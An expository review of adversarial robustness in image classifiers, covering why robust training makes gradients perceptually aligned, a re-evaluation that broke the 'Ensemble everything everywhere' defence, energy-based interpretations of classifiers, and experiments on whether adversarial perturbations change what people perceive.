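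∇log P(c | x) = ∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)

A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right at a moderate noise level. One is the direction that makes a noisy picture more natural for a given class, and the other is the direction that makes it more natural in general. Subtracting the general direction from the class one leaves the direction specific to the class.

The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The first number in each cell is for an L2 limit of 0.5, and the second is for an L∞ limit of 8/255, or 4/255 on STL, a dataset of larger images with only 5,000 training images. ViT stands for vision transformer.

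| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT | STL, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Aligned with class averages | 47.3 / 11.2 | 13.7 / 0.2 | 58.9 / 33.7 | 19.9 / 2.8 |
| Aligned with diffusion directions | 55.4 / 24.0 | 61.0 / 22.1 | 66.0 / 43.5 | 29.3 / 8.2 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 60.8 / 19.6 | 43.0 / 8.1 | 46.0 / 23.3 | 30.5 / 8.0 |
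| Adversarial, L∞ | 56.6 / 37.6 | 42.8 / 24.6 | 46.3 / 28.3 | 26.3 / 14.6 |

Training for alignment clearly made the classifiers more robust. With the diffusion directions, robustness was often close to that of adversarial training and sometimes much better. The largest advantages came where adversarial training does poorly, on the small STL dataset and on a transformer trained from scratch. That transformer was also trained only on small CIFAR-10 images, so its results may not hold for large pretrained transformers. Accuracy on unperturbed images again fell as robustness rose, from 93.6% to 78.6% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

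Ganz and colleagues found that raising λ made the pictures more readable and the classifier more robust. Adding their alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the L∞ attack from 43.5% to 45.8%.

It is less clear whether perceptual alignment itself caused the gains. Pointing every gradient for a class toward one arbitrary training image of that class is a crude way to capture what makes an image look more like the class, yet on ResNet-18 it gave 46.6% accuracy under the L2 attack, not far below the diffusion directions. Much of the benefit may come from giving the gradient any smooth, consistent direction. Training with smooth but meaningless directions would test that. On the transformer, though, the crude directions helped far less, so the quality of the directions seems to matter there.

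The classifier was not trained on perturbed images, but the diffusion model that supplied the best directions had learned from noisy images. Some of what the classifier learned may therefore come indirectly from training on noise.

### A defence with readable perturbations

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model is robust if adversarial attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. They supported it with a defence that needs no adversarial training.

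The defence makes copies of a CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and passes all the copies to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several internal layers then score the classes, and a procedure called CrossMax combines their scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. For each class, it then takes the third-highest value across the layers, so badly wrong scores from one layer can't determine the answer on their own.

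Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on their classifier produced readable pictures of the target class. They also reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, which rivalled those of the best adversarially trained classifiers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack had missed many adversarial examples because of gradient masking, meaning the gradient does not lead to adversarial examples even though they exist nearby. The random changes made the loss jump up and down between neighbouring images, and CrossMax obscured the gradient further.

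They first checked this with a version of the defence modified to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of images. They then trained the defence with its published code and strengthened the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
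| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result after adding a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Each result comes from 100 test images and varied by about two to four percentage points between runs, far too little to explain the drop. The CIFAR-10 figures start at 62% instead of 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger models behind some of their results. Zhang and colleagues could not attack those models directly, but the models have the same structure as the ones they tested.

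Fort found a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. The accuracies in the table come from the corrected version.

Some of the perturbations that defeated the defence were clearly readable, including one that changed the classifier's prediction from "cat" to "dog", but others were not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness. They mention ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had interpretable gradients but was only modestly robust.

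A prior in the search can also make attacks on an undefended model readable, which is a further difficulty for the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves got readable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, using the sum over resolutions that Direct Ascent Synthesis later adopted. Any test of the hypothesis must therefore use the same search for every model.

In these experiments, the classifiers with readable perturbations were somewhat robust. Under attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which reduce ordinary networks to about 0% accuracy, the multi-resolution defence kept 11%, Aggarwal and colleagues' network trained at 1/255 kept 4.5%, and the ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues aligned with diffusion directions kept 24%. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed in strength, but a viewer could not have told from the pictures alone which classifier was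 hardest to fool.

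## Why robust training makes gradients readable

The adversarial training objective has no term for how gradients look, so the visible features in a robust classifier's gradients are a side effect. Srinivas and colleagues give a geometric explanation, in which robust training mainly removes the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold. Another explanation is that the class scores also define a probability distribution over images, and robust training makes this distribution more realistic.

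### Robustness off the manifold, gradients along it

As before, P projects onto the tangent space of the data manifold at an image x. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let u_off = (I − P)u be the part of it that leads straight off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues call a score f off-manifold robust to degree ρ₁ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

This measure is relative, so a score with a small ρ₁ may still respond strongly to noise, but nearly all of the response comes from changes along the manifold.

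They call the gradient on-manifold aligned to degree ρ₂ if

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

The left-hand side is the off-manifold share of the gradient. For the gradient (1, 5) in the two-pixel example, it is 25/26, or about 96%.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios are equal in the limit of small noise. Over a short distance the score is nearly linear, so noise u changes it by about ∇f · u. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². The noise u_off changes the score only through the off-manifold part of the gradient, so its average squared change is σ²‖(I − P)∇f‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the off-manifold share.

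The theorem is close to an identity, but it lets us study the direction of a classifier's gradients by asking which input changes have little effect on its output. With larger noise, the curvature of the score and of the manifold also matters, and the two ratios can differ.

### Why a uniform penalty removes the off-manifold part first

Adversarial training treats all directions alike. Within a small L2 distance ε, the loss can rise by about ε times the length of its gradient, so adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on gradient length. Srinivas and colleagues analyse a penalty on the squared length, which splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold term:

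loss + λ‖∇f‖² = loss + λ‖P∇f‖² + λ‖(I − P)∇f‖²

All the training images lie on the manifold, so the loss depends on how the score varies along it. Shrinking the off-manifold part of the gradient lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy, whereas shrinking the on-manifold part lowers the penalty but makes the classes harder to separate.

Suppose the two-pixel data consist of (1, 0) with the label +1 and (−1, 0) with the label −1, and let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The average squared loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not contain w₂. Training on this loss alone moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its starting value. Weight decay adds λ(w₁² + w₂²). For a linear score, this is the same as penalizing the squared length of the gradient. The minimum is then at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0, so λ = 0.1 gives w₁ of about 0.91.

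Each training step of size η multiplies w₂ by 1 − 2ηλ, so a weak penalty takes many steps to remove w₂. The table gives the result of 1,000 steps of size 0.1, starting from w₂ = 5.

| Penalty λ | w₁ | w₂ | Off-manifold share of the gradient | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 96% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 4.09 | 94% | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.008 |
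| 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.64 |

A moderate penalty removes w₂ with little effect on w₁, but a strong one weakens w₁ considerably. Real robust networks are also less confident on ordinary images. According to Salvatore and colleagues, they are typically 60–70% confident on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident.

For any linear score, weight decay makes the final weights a weighted sum of the training images. If the images lie in a linear subspace, so do the weights, and perturbations perpendicular to that subspace don't change the score. Deep networks are harder to analyse because the same weights affect the score both on and off the manifold, so training may not be able to shrink one part of the gradient without affecting the other. Srinivas and colleagues offer the argument as a reason to expect off-manifold robustness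 in deep networks, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

### Signal and distractor

Their other theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier that anyone could build with exact knowledge of how the images of each class are distributed. By Bayes' rule, and assuming equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇log P(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ P(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

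Each term on the right is a direction in which images become more or less typical of some class. Srinivas and colleagues assume that these directions lie along the data manifold. If they do, their weighted sum does too.

Strictly, the classifier is undefined off the manifold, where every class has probability zero. The data are therefore assumed to be slightly noisy. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ surrounds the two points in the example, the log-odds of the label +1 are 2x₁/σ². The terms in x₂ are the same for both classes and cancel, so the best classifier does not depend on x₂, the pixel that never varies in the clean data.

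The same cancellation can happen to pixels that do vary. Suppose cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues call the background the distractor, meaning the largest set of pixels whose contents are statistically independent of the label. The remaining pixels are the signal. If the distractor contributes the same gradient d for every class, its total contribution is d − Σⱼ P(j | x) d = 0 because the probabilities add to one, so the gradient highlights only the animal.

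The cancellation is guaranteed only if signal and distractor also vary independently of each other within each class, which the definition of a distractor doesn't require. Suppose one pixel shows only the lighting b, which is unrelated to the label y, and another shows y + b. The lighting pixel is a distractor by that definition, but subtracting it from the other pixel recovers the label exactly, so an ideal classifier would use both pixels equally.

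The signal can also include more than the object. If horses usually appear under blue skies, the sky predicts the label and so counts as signal. Srinivas and colleagues note that, for this reason, datasets with many varied classes may have no distractor at all. Ordinary MNIST has none either, because its background is blank. When there is no distractor, the whole image is signal, so a gradient along the signal need not pick out an object.

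They conjecture that people see gradients as aligned exactly when the gradients lie along the signal. Neither theorem establishes this claim about human perception.

### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of robustness training. They used L2 adversarial training, training on noisy images, a penalty on gradient length and a penalty on how much noise changes the output. They estimated the tangent space at each image using an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code. They then perturbed the images with random noise of a fixed length, either along the estimated tangent space or perpendicular to it.

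With little or no robustness training, the networks reacted more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger training steadily reduced the off-manifold reaction and left the on-manifold reaction about the same. Only very strong training reduced the on-manifold reaction, and accuracy then fell steeply. The reactions shrank in the same order as in the two-pixel table, across all the training methods.

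A network that is less sensitive to off-manifold noise in this test has a gradient closer to the manifold than a random direction would be, but most of the gradient may still lie off the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and the autoencoder gives 128 tangent directions, which leaves 2,944 off-manifold directions. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the network would be equally sensitive to both kinds of noise on average, even though 96% of the gradient's squared length would be off-manifold.

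The estimated tangent space may also be too large. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a class vary in far fewer than 128 directions, so some of the noise counted as on-manifold may have led away from real images.

Measuring readability required more proxies. Ideally, a classifier's gradient would be compared with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has that classifier. Srinivas and colleagues instead compared it with a diffusion model's estimate of the log-density gradient, ∇log p(x), which is the direction in which an image becomes more natural. (Researchers call this gradient the score, but it is not a class score.) They made the comparison with LPIPS, which compares AlexNet's responses to two pictures and generally agrees with human judgments of similarity.

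By this measure, alignment rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then fell. Srinivas and colleagues call the three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. They found the same rise and fall on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Publicly available robust ImageNet classifiers showed only the rise, but none of these was excessively robust. The peak also fits the bird-localization results of Aggarwal and colleagues, where training with the smallest perturbation limit worked better than training with the largest.

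The density gradient differs from the ideal because it includes changes that make the background more natural, while a Bayes-optimal classifier would ignore a true distractor. A classifier that highlighted only the animal would therefore score lower. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the researchers also summed the gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with a diffusion model that received no class label. This tests whether a direction resembles a natural change to the image, not whether it shows a particular class. Comparisons for single classes showed the same pattern.

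LPIPS is a proxy for human judgment, and its agreement with people was tested on distorted patches of photographs, not pictures of gradients. The researchers also chose the diffusion model's noise level by eye, picking the one that made its density gradients look best, but they did so before comparing any classifiers.

The geometric argument explains the rise in alignment better than the fall. In the two-pixel table, a very strong penalty shortens the gradient but leaves it pointing along the manifold. Excessively robust networks evidently lose something else, perhaps the on-manifold details that distinguish the classes.

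Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal-distractor distinction by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit at random and adding noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The robust network's gradients also looked aligned. But the letter always has the same shape, so noise on it is off the data manifold as well as outside the signal. Repeating the test with a letter that varies from image to image would show which of the two matters.

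### The density hidden in a classifier

Srinivas and colleagues took gradients of the logits, the class scores before the softmax converts them into probabilities. Their theorem about Bayes-optimal classifiers concerns the probabilities, so it doesn't directly predict what these gradients should look like. For that, they rely on the energy-based account.

The softmax gives class y the probability exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x)). Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, point out that the same logits can define a joint distribution over images and labels:

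p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

The class scores f_y(x) define a joint density over images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. The energy E(x, y) is −f_y(x), so low energy means high probability. Summing over the labels gives a density for images, p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z, and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the softmax. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but it does not depend on x, so the gradient of log p(x, y) with respect to x is ∇f_y(x). Raising a class score is therefore the same as making the image more probable under the density for that class.

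Ordinary training leaves this density undetermined. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 102 and 100, although the implied density is e¹⁰⁰ times higher. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If g(x) = c · x, where c holds the pixel values of a drawing of a cat, this adds the drawing to every class's logit gradient for every photograph, while the classifier gives the same answers as before.

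*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered VGG19 network. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of a picture instead of the football in it. Heatmaps computed after the softmax matched those of the original network.

The gradient of a log-probability is unaffected, because

∇log P(i | x) = ∇f_i(x) − Σⱼ P(j | x) ∇f_j(x)

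and g cancels in the subtraction. This is the Bayes formula again, with logits in place of log-densities. A classifier can therefore have the ideal log-probability gradient even if its logits describe a poor density, as long as the error is the same for every class. An attack that raises a log-probability is safe from the drawn cat, while an attack that raises a single logit will display it.

Log-probability gradients are not fully reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a fine ripple can make the gradient of the loss very large while barely changing the loss itself. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 can have a slope of 10.

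Like ordinary training, adversarial training does not determine the density. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack in each training step depends on them. But the attack follows the gradient of the loss, from which g cancels, so the argument does not apply to logit gradients. If a robust classifier's logits do describe realistic images, the cause must be the network's architecture or how training proceeds.

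### Changing the density on purpose

Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether a better density makes gradients more readable. They used score matching, which trains the logit gradient to match the density gradient of the data. That gradient is unknown, but an equivalent form of the objective doesn't require it. In practice, training lowers the logit of a noisy copy relative to that of the real image and keeps the logit's gradient short. They also trained one network to do the opposite of score matching and another with only a penalty on gradient length.

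All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100. The researchers started from random inputs and used gradient ascent to raise each network's logits, then used a separately trained classifier to identify the resulting pictures.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated pictures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
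| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6% | 80.1% |

None of the pictures was realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy, and these networks' gradients looked better aligned. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, and the last two did better. This is better evidence than a correlation across existing networks because the researchers deliberately changed the density in both directions.

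The plain gradient penalty beat score matching without explicitly modelling the density, which complicates the interpretation. Srinivas and Fleuret do not settle why it did so. The off-manifold argument offers a reason, since it applies directly to penalties on gradient length.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, applied the energy view to adversarial training. Summing over the labels gives an image the energy E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)), so the usual classification loss is E(x, y) − E(x). An attack raises this loss, and they found that it also raised E(x, y) throughout 50 passes over CIFAR-10. Each weight update then lowered E(x, y) at the attacked image. Repeating this makes the energy low and flat around real images, so a search for lower energy is less likely to end far from them.

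The updates had no consistent effect on E(x), as expected if the objective leaves a common function of x free. Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped E(x) during generation and followed only the logit, which produced better images of ships. The logit could have contained anything, but in the networks they trained it evidently contained useful structure.

Their maps show how the energy changes as each image moves in two random directions. Nearly all random directions lead off the data manifold, so a flat map also shows off-manifold robustness, and the two accounts make the same prediction here. Both also explain why training on random noise can work. Zhu and colleagues found that training with noise of standard deviation 8/255 gave hardly recognizable shapes, while 24/255 gave recognizable cars, birds and ships. They describe noise as a blind attack that must be larger because it rarely hits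 the most damaging direction.

### Training one network to classify, resist attacks and generate

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the density directly, alongside the classifier. At each training step, they drew images from the model by noisy gradient descent on its energy, then updated the model to raise the energy of those images and lower the energy of real ones. The resulting joint energy model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family.

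They then started from noise and searched for images that each classifier labelled "car" with more than 90% confidence. For the standard network, the resulting images were unstructured noise. For an adversarially trained network, they had some structure but looked unrealistic. For the joint model, parts of a car were visible. Training a classifier to also model the density of images can therefore make attacks readable without adversarial training.

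The joint model is much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Grathwohl and colleagues found it considerably more robust than a model with standard training, but less robust than an adversarially trained model at many perturbation sizes. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the joint model has only 4.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and proposes a method that adds adversarial images to the joint distribution. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. JEAT is the method Zhu and colleagues developed from their analysis, and WEAT is an energy-based version of TRADES.

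| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy model | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 28.4% | 38.2 |
| WEAT, starting images from principal components | 83.4% | 49.0% | 30.7 |
| WEAT, same starting method as the new model | 83.4% | 49.0% | 177.9 |
| Adversarial term of the new method alone | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| New method | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

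WEAT's FID rose from 30.7 to 177.9 when only the starting images changed. Much of the realism in a robust classifier's pictures can therefore come from the starting images, which is also relevant to the class-specific ones used by Santurkar and colleagues. Training with the adversarial term alone also gave poor pictures, but that run collapsed at epoch 41, so it is a weak test of adversarial training in general.

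Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by energy gaps. Attacks raised the average energy E(x, y) by 10.2 for a standard network, 5.9 for the joint model and 1.5 for an adversarially trained one. But E(x, y) is minus the logit of the correct class, so a small gap means that attacks barely lower that logit, which is close to a definition of robustness. Their comparison of real and generated images is more informative. The energies of the two overlapped much more for joint models than for adversarially trained ones. Jiang and colleagues measured robustness with standard attacks that they did not adapt to their method, so the robustness figures need independent testing, as the multi-resolution defence did.

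In earlier work, Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, also combined adversarial and joint energy-based training, and got better CIFAR-10 pictures than with either a robust classifier or a joint energy model alone. Joint energy models remain difficult to use. Grathwohl and colleagues' training runs regularly diverged, and *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) describes the models as worse generators than dedicated ones, with sampling as a bottleneck. Researchers have tested them almost exclusively on images, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026).

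### The balance that best matches people

Modelling the density may make gradients more readable. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more of it is better by training joint energy models with different weights α on the density term, from 0 (classification only) to 1 (density only). The study kept the architecture and data fixed and compared the models with people on six benchmarks.

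The best match was always at an intermediate weight. This weight was about 0.5 to 0.6 for judgments of image similarity and gloss and for two tests with altered images, and 0.8 for predicting how often people disagree about a label. In pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best mixed models chose the shape nearly 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

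In the benchmark most relevant to readable gradients, people clicked on the parts of a photograph that helped them recognize the object. The models' importance maps matched the maps of these clicks best at α = 0.3. With classification alone, the models' maps were diffuse and fragmented, and with too much weight on the density, they became less focused on the object.

This resembles the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found at moderate robustness, but this experiment varied the training objective and did not measure resistance to attacks. The ImageNet models also worked on codes from a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels. The same autoencoder without joint training matched people less well, so the autoencoder alone does not explain the peak. The signal-distractor distinction may explain the loss of focus, because a density model has to represent the background even when the background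 is irrelevant to the label.

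## When a readable perturbation stops being adversarial

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until a classifier outputs "cat". If people also see a cat in the result, the attacker has turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and the classifier has not made a mistake. The more clearly a perturbation shows the target class, the weaker the case that the classifier's output is wrong.

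### Two standards for a mistake

Whether an attack has succeeded depends on which label counts as correct. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compare the classifier's answer with the label that people gave the original image. They assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use the label that people give the final image. They call an image x an unrestricted adversarial example if

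h(x) ≠ f(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's answer and h(x) is the answer of a human judge. The image must look realistic enough for people to label it, but it need not be close to any existing photograph.

A change that alters the true class is a counterfactual. Casper and colleagues call an attack "disguised" if people can easily describe what it shows and it does not resemble the target class. The table compares these cases, starting from a photograph of a dog.

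| Case | What people see afterwards | Classifier's answer | Wrong by the original label? | Wrong by people's new label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | dog | cat | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual | cat | cat | yes | no |
| Change that the classifier misses | cat | dog | no | yes |
| Disguised attack | dog with a small crane pasted in | pufferfish | yes | yes |

The standards give different answers for the two middle rows, where the perturbation has changed what people see. Elsayed and colleagues object to defining adversarial examples as inputs that a model labels differently from people, because by that definition people could never be fooled. They point out that whether a number is prime does not depend on human opinion. Photographs are harder, because a perturbed image may no longer depict a real scene, which leaves its true class unclear. In practice, Elsayed and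 colleagues also rely on human judgment, but from people with unlimited time to look.

### Checking the labels with people

Song and colleagues trained a GAN to make unrestricted examples, using a generator that takes a class label as well as a code. They fixed the class, such as the digit 3, and searched for a code whose image the attacked classifier would mislabel. The loss also kept the code near a random starting point, which made the results more varied, and favored images that a separate classifier still classified as a 3.

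A generator can fail to draw the requested digit, so people checked the results. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image did not belong to any class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that small perturbations cannot change most of a classifier's answers. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the proofs limited an attacker's success rate to 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The unrestricted attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The proofs still hold because they cover only images close to existing ones.

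The classifiers mislabelled every generated image by design, so these percentages are the shares of images in which people saw the intended digit. For the digit 1, they were only 48.3% and 57.3%. Without the human check, the researchers would have counted about half of the supposed 1s as classifier errors, although people did not see a 1 in them.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the remaining images were ambiguous. Song and colleagues took images made to fool an adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that had passed the human check, and gave them to five other classifiers, which labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly. If the images had come to look like the target class, the other classifiers should have chosen that class more often.

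In a separate test, workers saw a generated image beside a real one and correctly picked out the generated one 77–78% of the time; guessing would give 50%. People could therefore often recognize the digit and also notice that something was wrong with the picture. They recognized the digit requested from the generator, so these images are readable but don't look like the target class.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

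Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people. They added a layer that imitates the eye's blurring to each of ten ImageNet networks, then optimized each perturbation against all ten together. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

In one condition, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target more often than chance. A general loss of image quality could not have produced this result, because it would not favour either answer.

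In another condition, the correct class was among the answer choices. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one for 22 of 35 participants on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage.

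*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, probably using the same data. The upright perturbation raised participants' error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect was much larger on the ten networks, which misclassified every attacked image.

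Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object, so they conclude that their perturbations fooled hurried people without changing the true class. Veerabadran and colleagues give some reason for caution, because in the untimed version of their cat and dog test, people made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. They suggest that the larger perturbations may work partly by covering up details that people need to tell the animals apart.

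### Subtle perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller perturbations, between 2 and 16 brightness levels, and unlimited viewing time. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to pick the more cat-like image in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

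The question is odd, but the design rules out several simple explanations, such as a preference for the sharper or less distorted image. People with that preference would choose the same image whichever question they had to answer. Participants' choices instead followed the perturbation 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even with perturbations of 2 brightness levels, participants chose the expected image 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

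People made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even at 16 levels. These perturbations are therefore adversarial by both standards, although they push people slightly towards the target class. They are still not readable, because a person who picks the more cat-like omelette 52% of the time cannot point to a cat in it. The perturbation is neither recognizable nor target-like.

People tended to find images attacked through a transformer more target-like than images attacked through a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of the picture more closely, but this correlated only weakly with people's preferences (0.16).

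### Perturbations that change what people report

Perturbations made with robust classifiers had a much stronger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran PGD on ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They showed the resulting images for 200 milliseconds to 119 people recruited online, who chose among nine animal categories.

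The main experiments allowed perturbations with an L2 length of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random perturbations of length 30 hardly affect what people see. A perturbation of that length spread over the whole image changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels.

When an attack on a network trained with an L2 limit of 3 only had to make the network wrong, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack had a target class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Mixing in as much of a real photograph of the target class as the limit allowed also had almost no effect.

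This comparison undermines the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. The perturbations for the ordinary and robust networks had the same size limit, but only the robust network's regularly changed what people reported. People therefore need to look at a perturbed image to judge whether it still belongs to its original class.

Gaziv and colleagues count every answer that differs from the original label as a human error, but many of the images that drew such answers are counterfactuals by Song and colleagues' standard. If the robust classifier labels an image "cat" and 60% of human answers are also "cat", neither the classifier nor those people are clearly wrong. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that haste was not the main cause. But the experiments did not include unlimited viewing, so they don't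 show how many of the images had really changed class.

The match between people and the robust network was also imperfect. The perturbation typically had to be about twice as strong for people to change their answers as often as a second network trained in the same way did. An attack on a robust classifier also does not always produce a counterfactual, since 40% of the answers missed the target.

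### Where robust classifiers and people part ways

A newer experiment looked for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree with one another. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each picture, they chose two classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched BigGAN's codes for an image x that maximized

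log f₁(lion | x) + log f₂(race car | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. The search used no gradients. It tried 22 codes at a time and moved towards the ones that scored best.

The first classifier labels the result a lion, and the second labels it a race car. If people see one of these, the picture is an unrestricted adversarial example for the classifier that chose the other label. The researchers don't decide in advance which classifier that will be.

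Sixty people judged the 1,008 pictures by choosing between each picture's two classes, with ten people judging each picture. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time. Each of the four classifiers predicted it 49–51% of the time on pictures made to expose its disagreements. The four had to average about 50%, because any answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers that disagree about a picture. They could still have differed from one another, but none was clearly closer to people than the others.

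A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still selected because they confuse robust classifiers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Following a robust classifier's gradient can produce pictures that people recognize as the target, even if the classifier and people disagree about many other pictures. Reznik and colleagues likewise argue that this transfer requires only a partial match between the classifier and people. Readable attacks on robust classifiers can therefore still be adversarial, but finding them may require searching specifically for pictures on which the classifier and people disagree.

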